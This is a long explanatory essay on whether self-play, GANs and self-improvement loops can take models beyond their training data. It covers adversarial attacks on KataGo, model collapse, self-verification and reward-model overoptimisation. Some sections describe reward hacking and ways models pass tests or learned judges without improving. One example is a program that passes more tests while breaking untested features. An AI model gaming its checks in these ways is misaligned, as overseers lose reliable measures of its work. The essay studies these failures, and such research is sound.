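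loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if it lost, and the sum runs over all the moves. The first term trains the network to predict winners, and the second trains it to choose the moves the search rated highest. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large, which reduces overfitting.

The search is more reliable than the network's first guess because it applies the rules to examine positions closer to the end of the game, which are usually easier to judge. The rules also score a finished game exactly. Better judgements of late positions then improve the judgement of earlier ones, so new information keeps entering the loop without any human adding it.

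### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. AlphaGo Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

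Silver and colleagues also held a tournament and rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Trained on human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

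AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee overstates what self-play contributed, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, the newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used almost the same algorithm and network design but also learned from human games and used features designed by humans.

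A more direct test supports premise 2. The team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences and eventually preferred variations that professionals had not known. Human examples were evidently unnecessary, and copying them closely did not produce the strongest play.

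The method was not peculiar to Go, as Silver and colleagues showed with AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to competition. Playing against a copy of itself kept the program's games even, as premise 1 requires. But the better moves came from the search, without which the finished program was rated 2,130 Elo points lower, and the rules determined who won each game. The HuffPost contributor's description of two networks spurring each other on omits both the search and the rules.

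### When competition goes in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample to premise 3, which assumes that beating the latest opponent is progress. The table shows what the player choosing the row wins or loses against each choice by the opponent.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Equal mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

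Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version, which always plays rock. It learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors to beat paper, and the one after that learns rock. Each version beats its predecessor, but the program ends up back where it started. This can happen because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. The two players in the Dirac-GAN circled similarly because each responded only to the other's current position.

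The remedy is to train the program against a pool of its past versions. If the pool has ten versions, of which five play rock, three play paper and two play scissors, then rock scores −0.1 on average, paper +0.3 and scissors −0.2, so the program adds another paper player. It keeps adding paper until scissors scores better. The shares overshoot at first, but the swings become smaller, and in the long run each choice approaches a third of the pool. As the last column of the table shows, no opponent can gain anything against an equal mix. However, this is true only of the pool as a whole, and the latest version is still easy to beat on its own.

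StarCraft II has this structure on a much larger scale. An early attack can defeat a player who invests in the economy, strong defences can defeat the early attack, and the investing player can outgrow one who spends everything on defences. An agent that practised only against its latest copy could forget how to handle an old strategy once that copy stopped using it. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that kept frozen copies of past agents and matched new agents against them, most often the ones that were still hard to beat. The league also included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents.

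AlphaStar reached the level of the best human players, but its first agents learned by imitating human games, so it is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero for learning without human data. The curriculum argument requires only an improving opponent, but the league adds the requirement that the learner face varied opponents, including some it has already beaten.

AlphaGo Zero seemed not to need a league. Silver and colleagues reported that it learned smoothly, without the oscillations they had expected from earlier research. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki, an AlphaStar researcher who now works at Silver's company, and his colleagues suggested an explanation based on circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They argued that in real games such as Go, these circles become rarer as players get stronger. If so, weak opponents with odd strategies should rarely beat a superhuman program.

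### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that program rather than to play Go well. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see its parameters. During games it could only place stones and pass, like any other player.

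The first adversary led the Go program KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule that kept KataGo from passing early stopped the attack completely.

Wang's team then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until a move or so before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo explored ten million, which takes more than an hour per move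 on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and human amateurs beat the adversary. This circle at the very top of the game is strong evidence against the idea that circles disappear as players improve.

Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

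### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against an updated KataGo that examined 4,096 continuations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. They ran their own arms race, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns improving for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might fail to recognise a large ring.

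| Defended program | Continuations explored per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91%, with a trick that involves no ring |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program against an adversary from outside the arms race | 512 | 81% |
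| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, though training against attacks did make KataGo harder to beat. The outside adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo explored 4,096 continuations, but creating that adversary took less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it attacked.

The arms race is the most informative of these experiments because it closely resembles the process the curriculum argument describes. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time, and then the adversary had to find a new way to win. Both sides made progress rather than going in circles, since each could generally beat all its opponents from earlier rounds. But nearly every successful attack was another version of the ring. KataGo learned defences against particular rings but never the general lesson, which Tseng and colleagues note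 is easy to teach to human beginners.

Self-play itself is the suspected cause. Both players use the same network, so neither is likely to set a trap that the other would fall into, because neither has learned that the trap works. A shared weakness therefore doesn't lead to lost games or produce a training signal. The transformer program's failure fits this explanation, although a different design or a much deeper network might still solve the problem.

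More varied opponents might also help, as they did in StarCraft. Tseng and colleagues recommend methods that train a population of players, but did not test them. They also found that their arms race used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to learn to resist them, so a broader search for weaknesses would take a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes *MAESTRO*, a method that varies the curriculum by choosing opponents and environments together, since an opponent may be difficult only in certain environments.

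### What carries over to GANs

For games with fixed rules and a clear winner, premise 2 holds with little qualification. People had to write the rules, but they didn't have to label positions or supply example games. Premise 1 also holds, and even Wang's team relied on it to attack KataGo. A new adversary lost almost every game against the full KataGo, so the team started it against early versions with no search and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

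Premise 3 is true only of weaknesses that an opponent exploits. That was enough to take AlphaGo Zero far beyond the best human players, but it left gaps that self-play had not closed. Premise 4 holds for a long time but not forever. Perfect play is the upper limit in Go, and AdA levelled off much sooner because its world contained too little. Language models that set their own tasks are a more direct test of whether such gains can extend beyond a single game.

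GANs and self-play both involve competition, but only self-play keeps the competitors evenly matched automatically. In Go, one network plays both sides, so any improvement strengthens both at once. A GAN's generator and discriminator learn different skills at different speeds. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, the generator's gradient can vanish, leaving it with almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore have to keep the two networks balanced by hand.

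GAN training also has no independent measure of success. A Go program can exploit its opponent's mistakes, but the rules still determine who won, whereas a GAN's generator is scored by its opponent, the discriminator. When the generator fools the discriminator, either the image has improved or the discriminator has a blind spot, and the training signal is the same in both cases.

The generator has something like AlphaGo Zero's search. In Huang and Zhang's account of the original loss, each step moves the samples towards slightly better positions, much as AlphaGo Zero's training moves the network's predictions towards the search's choices. But the search follows the rules of the game to board positions that the network has not yet evaluated, so it can reveal that the network was wrong. The generator's improved positions come from the discriminator's current output, and the discriminator's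 only standard is a fixed set of real examples.

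## The case that adversarial training stops at its data

The data-bound view starts from the discriminator's dependence on real examples and holds that a GAN can imitate its data but never surpass them. Its main argument is a short deduction from the 2014 theorem, which is sound for GANs in the strict sense. Supporters can also cite information theory and experiments in which models got worse when trained on their own output, but both support the view less than they first appear to.

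### The fixed target

The deduction has four steps:

1. The generator's cost is lowest when its samples have exactly the data distribution, and at no other point.
2. There the density ratio is 1 for every sample, so an ideal discriminator gives each one a probability of one half.
3. The generator learns only from how the discriminator's output changes as a sample changes. An output of one half everywhere doesn't change, so the gradient is zero.
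4. Training therefore ends with a perfect imitator of the data.

This rules out improvements on the data as well as errors. Suppose a GAN learns from written solutions to arithmetic problems, 90% of them correct, and the generator somehow produces only correct ones. Correct solutions are then slightly more common among the generated samples than among the real ones, so an ideal discriminator gives each a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 0.47, of being real. It gives a wrong solution a probability of 1, because only the real data contain any. The generator's loss is −1.31, which is 0.07 above the minimum, and the generator can lower it only by making mistakes, until a tenth of its solutions are wrong. To get only correct solutions, an engineer would have to remove the wrong ones from the data or add a separate score for correctness, neither of which is part of a GAN.

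A finite dataset can limit the generator further. Goodfellow and colleagues proved their theorem for the full data distribution, but a discriminator that memorises its training images, as BigGAN's did, rewards copies of those images. Real generators usually fail to match their data exactly, but nothing in the training makes the differences improvements.

### What processing cannot add

The argument from information theory rests on the data-processing inequality. Let W be the thing of interest, X the data collected about it, and Y anything computed from X, with or without added randomness. Then

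I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, out of a possible 1. Copying or rewording the report can't raise that figure, and neither can a debate about it between two people who didn't see the coin.

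The two networks of a GAN are in the same position as those two people. W is the variety of human faces, X is the collection of photographs, and Y is the trained generator. No matter how long the networks train, the generator can't contain more information about faces than the photographs do, apart from what the engineers built in.

That exception matters in practice. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, include background information in the inequality as a second input alongside the data. For example, the transformer GAN of 2025 uses DINOv2's features, so it can contain information that its own dataset lacks, but only information from the separate image collection used to train DINOv2.

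### Models trained on their own output

If a generator's samples become the training data for the next generator, and so on, nothing new enters from outside. Zenil and colleagues show that even perfect training then changes nothing. When a model with distribution R learns to predict samples from its predecessor, Q, its average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the predecessor's own randomness, which the successor can't affect. The second term is zero only when R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

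Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described how a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, loses rare events first and eventually most of its variety. They called this model collapse, which is different from mode collapse, a failure within a single GAN's training. If one image in 1,000 shows an eye patch, a sample of 1,000 images contains no eye patch about 37% of the time. A model that fits this sample perfectly will never draw one, and neither will its successors. Imperfect training makes the loss worse. Zenil and colleagues calculate the average loss when each generation simply copies the frequencies in a sample of size N. The chance that two randomly drawn items are of different kinds is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples, it halves in about 690 generations.

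Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, then had it write a continuation for every short block of that text. The continuations made up an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next generation. Later generations still learned part of the task, but less well. These models produced more of the text that was most likely under the first model, along with some that it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

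Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, traced most of the damage to discarding the real data. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose from generation to generation when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

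Their proof for linear models explains the difference. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten units. Under accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the total data, and generation *i* adds only about 1/*i*² units. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, therefore stays below 1.65 units however many generations there are. With variational autoencoders, another type of image generator, accumulation only slowed the decline, and later generations of faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

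Researchers still disagree about whether keeping real data is enough to prevent collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays below some limit. A stricter definition counts any lasting loss as collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites another proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data.

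The total share of real data added over all generations may matter more than the share in any one of them. In a model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation mixes a share of the true distribution into the current one. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. This assumes that each generation draws on the true distribution itself, but an engineer who reuses one old dataset has only a sample of it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* found that image generators lose quality or variety unless each generation gets enough fresh real data.

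For self-improvement, how good a model is when it levels off matters more than whether it levels off. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that training loops which keep their original real data level off at a quality no better than the first generation's. The paper's method uses a model's synthetic images as examples of what to avoid, which can bring its output closer to the real data but doesn't train it to go beyond them.

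These findings concern chains of models. A single GAN is different because its discriminator sees real examples from the original data at every step. The experiments are therefore evidence against a more ambitious plan, in which GANs train their own successors without new data, but they do not show that GAN training degrades a model.

### Predicting text can take more skill than writing it

Predicting what people write can require more skill than writing it, so the deduction doesn't limit a language model to the skill of the people it imitates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this point by calling GPT models predictors rather than imitators. One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text into a code and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A web page might list such codes, each followed by its text. The page's author chose each text first and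 then computed the code, but a model that predicts the page from left to right sees the code first and could predict the text reliably only by reversing the function.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their data came from a cellular automaton, a row of 0s and 1s that a fixed rule updates step by step. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule four times to a row of 32 cells. The model had to predict the result without seeing the first few cells, so it had to infer them. It learned to do this as well as possible, although the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. So a model trained only to match a distribution can acquire a skill that the source of the data never used.

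Ordinary GANs gain much less from this than language models do. A generator produces the whole sample at once, so it can choose a text, compute its code and put the code first, as the web page's author did. Even a discriminator that checked every pair would find nothing wrong. Finzi and colleagues attribute the extra skill to training that makes a model evaluate the probability of any given example, which a GAN generator never has to do. Evaluating that probability can be far harder than producing a typical example.

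A conditional GAN, which receives part of each example as input, is an exception. A generator given only the code would have to reverse it to produce a matching text. The task is then hard because of which part the model must fill in, and a model trained by ordinary prediction would face the same problem without an adversary.

Even for language models, training on a hard task doesn't guarantee a skilled model. A model that can't reverse the code will spread its probability over many texts and have a higher loss. Skill at prediction also doesn't automatically improve what a model produces. A model that could predict every blunder of a weak chess player would make the same blunders if it continued that player's game faithfully.

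### Averaging out mistakes

Imitators can do better than their demonstrators if the demonstrators make different mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the right move 60% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among four wrong ones. A perfect imitator is also right 60% of the time. But players choose each wrong move only 10% of the time, so a program that always plays the most common move is right every time.

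Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. In the usual form, a temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the right move's share becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. The last column of the table shows the case where 60% of players fall for the same trap and the rest find the right move.

| Temperature | Right, if mistakes are scattered | Right, if most players share a mistake |
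|---|---|---|
| 1 (faithful imitation) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with real games in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained language-model-style networks on the written moves of chess games from the site Lichess, without giving them the rules. One network's data included only players rated up to 1000, another's up to 1300 and a third's up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at about 1500, well above anyone in their data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger players' moves were less varied, which left fewer scattered mistakes to average out. Their measurements of common positions fit this explanation.

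Zhang and colleagues also proved that faithful imitation could not have produced the gain. If every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a perfect imitator scores the average of their results, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's result. Sampling at low temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. They caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

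Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea outside chess. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts about it and were wrong about the rest in different ways. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but stayed close to the experts' own level at a temperature of 1.

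A model that perfectly imitates many specialists can be more capable than any one of them, and Abreu and colleagues also identify two ways this can happen without voting. If experts write mostly about what they know, the model can learn each topic from the people who are right about it. It may also combine facts from different experts, such as one who knows which town a person was born in and another who knows which country the town is in.

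These gains are real, so "no better than its data" is too crude a description of an imitator. But they don't contradict the deduction, because training still pushes the model to match the data distribution, mistakes included. The vote happens after training, when someone lowers the temperature. Engineers can do something similar with a GAN by drawing its noise only from near the centre of the bell curve, which makes the images more typical but less varied.

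The vote also works only once. If a successor trains on answers produced at a temperature near zero, each question has a single answer, so there is no disagreement to average out. The successor's data still contain the shared mistakes, but no longer include the correct answers a minority gave.

### Why AlphaZero does not violate the inequality

AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, which fit into a few hundred bytes, and a training method that a short program can describe. It ended with tens of millions of parameters and superhuman play, so it seems to have created information from nothing.

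Finzi and colleagues resolve this by pointing out that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules already determine the best move in every position, because a short program could find it by playing out every possible continuation. AlphaZero therefore adds no information in the technical sense. But no real computer could finish that search, so real players don't know the best moves until a feasible computation finds them.

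A simpler example from Zenil and colleagues shows the same distinction. Suppose a row of eight digits contains a single 1. The row fixes the position of the 1, which is 3 bits of information. Someone who reads only four digits gains 2 of those bits on average. Reading the rest tells them more without adding any information to the row.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. Consider every program P that can both generate examples and calculate their probabilities within a given time, and choose the one that minimises

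length of P in bits + average of log₂[1 / P(x)]

The second term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data, *x*, once the program is known. Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program. Random noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all outcomes as equally likely describes it as well as any program can.

By this measure, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost immediately. Under another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. A third rule, just as short, produced data with high epiplexity, and the models kept improving with more computation. So extra computation can produce a lot to learn or nothing, depending on the process that generates the data. Even when data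 has high epiplexity, its structure may not be useful for a particular task.

This weakens the argument from information theory considerably. The inequality applies to AlphaZero as much as to a GAN, yet AlphaZero went far beyond human play, so the inequality can't be what keeps a GAN from going beyond its data. A GAN also does a lot of computation, and it may well extract regularities of anatomy or lighting that no photographer could describe. The difference is that AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, while a GAN's generator is rewarded for producing images that resemble the photographs.

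### How far the argument reaches

In GANs proper, competition between the two networks can bring the generator closer to the data distribution, but any move past it raises the generator's loss. People can supply better data or select the best samples afterwards, but the improvement on the original data then comes from their choices. This limit is relative to the data, so a GAN trained on excellent examples could still be very capable.

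The same reasoning applies to any scheme that rewards resemblance to a fixed source. For example, a language model trained to pass for a stronger teacher has nothing left to gain once it matches that teacher. The reasoning doesn't apply to self-play or challenger–solver training, which reward winning or answers that score well. The first step of the deduction fails for those schemes, so it gives no reason to expect them to stop at the data.

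Even without that limit, there isn't yet reason to expect progress, because a model and its evaluator may still adapt to each other. How far such schemes can go depends on what scores the model.

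## The view that improvement lasts only with an outside check

On the outside-check view, a training loop can improve a model beyond its training data, but only as far as something can reliably distinguish the model's better outputs from its worse ones.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. A model generates examples, a checker with some outside knowledge accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on those that pass. The checker may be a person or a better model. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that early rounds can reduce the error, but that repeated rounds pull the model towards the checker's own estimate of the right answer. If that estimate is off by some amount, the model ends up off by the same amount. A stricter checker changes only how quickly this happens.

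They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. An image generator trained on 500 real digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, until its digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, its digits got much worse. The filtered model surpassed its 500 original images because the checker supplied extra information.

### The gap between answering and checking

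A model at the frontier may have no better model to check it. It might still be able to check itself, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage, known as the generation–verification gap. They had language models answer each question 128 times and then judge their own answers. In its simplest form, the measure is

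gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right, and keeps 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones. The kept answers are 80% accurate, up from 50% for the full set, so the gap is 30 percentage points. If the model then trains on the kept answers, its accuracy before filtering can approach 80%. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and training on them would not make it more accurate.

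A second round may add little. If the model kept those 10 wrong answers because it rated them as correct, it will probably keep the same mistakes next time. This fits what Song's team found on school mathematics problems, where the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied, so the models were less likely to find a right answer when given many attempts.

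The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, clearly benefited from checking themselves. One of them solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points by filtering its solutions. Smaller models gained almost nothing, even though a sudoku solution is easy to check in principle.

Those models are now old, and later work complicates the trivia result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were similarly better at recognising real stock prices and basketball scores than at producing them, for years with moderate written coverage.

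This doesn't directly contradict Song's team. Davidson's team mainly asked models to judge answers supplied by the experimenters, while Song's team had models judge their own answers. Models probably find their own mistakes harder to spot. Davidson's team also found a weakness in self-checking. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

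### Sharpening

Self-checking adds no outside information, so any improvement must come about in some other way. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that self-checking works by sharpening, which means shifting the model's probability towards responses that it already rates highly but seldom produces. The paper is by a different team from those behind *R-Zero* and R3GAN.

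A language model can miss its most probable answer because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to A, although the most likely complete answer starts with B.

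Finding the most likely complete answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang's team had models write 50 responses and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. On a range of reasoning tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. Training on the selected responses also improved the models.

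Sharpening also strengthens a model's confident mistakes, because it relies on the model's own ratings, whereas AlphaZero's search applies the rules of the game. Sharpening works only if good answers appear among the model's responses. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing among 50 responses. Huang's team showed that training that deliberately explores unlikely responses can partly overcome this limit.

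*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) measures how well a model answers and checks answers by how uncertain it is, so a model that becomes more confident in a wrong answer appears to improve.

### Which checks hold up under pressure

Training puts pressure on a check, because any bad output that passes earns a reward and becomes more common.

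| Check | What a pass establishes | How a model can pass without doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules and proof checkers | The win or the proof is valid | By exploiting one opponent's weakness, or proving a statement that doesn't express what people meant |
| Program tests | The program works on the tested inputs | By failing only on untested inputs |
| Majority vote | Most of the model's attempts agree | By making the same mistake consistently |
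| Learned judge | The output has features the judge prefers | By exaggerating those features, such as length |

The lower half of this ranking is debatable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks votes below learned judges because a vote comes entirely from the model in training. A judge with outside knowledge can catch a mistake that most attempts share, but a vote compares only final answers, so persuasive writing can't sway it. The survey finds that the strongest improvements tend to come from the most reliable checks, though it describes this as a qualitative pattern.

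Checking whether one AI system is better than another is harder than checking a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can approve every real improvement to a program while rejecting everything else. The proof uses a hypothetical new program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The theorem still allows a cautious check that never approves a bad change but misses some good ones, which may be enough for steady progress.

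Their result about limited tests matters more in practice. They constructed a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower true performance. For example, a program might pass one more test after each update while breaking two features that nobody tests.

Even with a sound check, a system is limited in what it can learn to do. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) studied a program-repair agent in 36,864 paired runs. Feedback from failed attempts let the agent find solutions with fewer checks but didn't change which tasks it could complete. It became able to complete a new task only when Lu changed what it had permission to do.

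### Training on a majority vote

Majority votes are attractive because they need no answer key. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model attempts it 11 times. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least six are right is

sum over *k* from 6 to 11 of C(11, *k*) · 0.6^*k* · 0.4^(11−*k*) ≈ 75%

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of 11. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Voting therefore helps on the first question and hurts on the second.

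Training on the vote makes the effect permanent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. The table uses a factor of 3 and assumes that the vote always picks the answer that was already most likely, as it nearly always would with enough attempts.

| Right at the start | After one update | After two | After three |
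|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| 40% | 18% | 7% | 2% |

The possible gain is limited. For example, if a model starts with 60% accuracy on 70 of 100 questions and 40% on the other 30, its average accuracy can rise from 54% to at most 70%.

Real training can go worse than this, because learning one answer affects the model's other answers. He's team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting worked as well as training with the correct answers. Later, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer but failed on 512 or more.

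*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the collapse to a tendency that affects every answer, such as a preference for a particular number. All the problems reinforce this tendency at once, while each problem's own answer gets only its share of the training. With more problems, the individual answers take longer to settle, which gives the shared tendency more time to take over. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem and earns full reward for agreeing with itself. In a small transformer, removing the shared tendency eliminated the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

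One result from He's team is harder to explain with the simple voting model. They trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all of its initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two other mathematics tests. Training on wrong answers can evidently strengthen habits that help on other problems, so the accuracy of the votes doesn't fully determine what a model learns from them.

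### Over-optimising a fixed judge

A learned judge can cover tasks where voting is impossible, such as writing a summary, but it is vulnerable to reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller judges on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's responses to score highly with a small judge, while tracking the score from the large reward model, which they treated as the true score.

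The true score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far optimisation has moved it. The results fitted two formulas:

true score when picking the best of *n* responses = d(α − βd)

true score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the growing damage from the judge's errors. Their values depend on the method and the judge. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of *n* gives:

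| Responses to choose from | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The judge scored its top pick from 22,000 responses higher than its top pick from 150, but the pick from 22,000 was worse. Larger judges and more preference data reduced this problem.

More data helps slowly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger stand-in for human raters and up to 300,000 comparisons between responses. They found that

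achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed, equal to d². When the data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M. A team that started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

### Whether a judge can keep up

A GAN's discriminator is harder to exploit than a fixed judge because it keeps learning to reject whatever the generator overproduces. The most direct way to test whether this holds for language models is to freeze the discriminator and see whether the generator learns to exploit it.

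Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining a judge *k* times over the same total distance *d* would add β*d* log *k* to the true score under reinforcement learning. Going from 1 round to 10 would add as much as going from 10 to 100. They assumed that the coefficients α and β stay the same from round to round. They didn't test the formula and expected it to fail for large *k*.

The estimate also assumes fresh human feedback in every round, just as a discriminator keeps receiving real examples. Because people keep correcting the judge, it is still an outside check. Without those corrections, the judge and the model could adapt to each other indefinitely, as the two players in the Dirac-GAN do.

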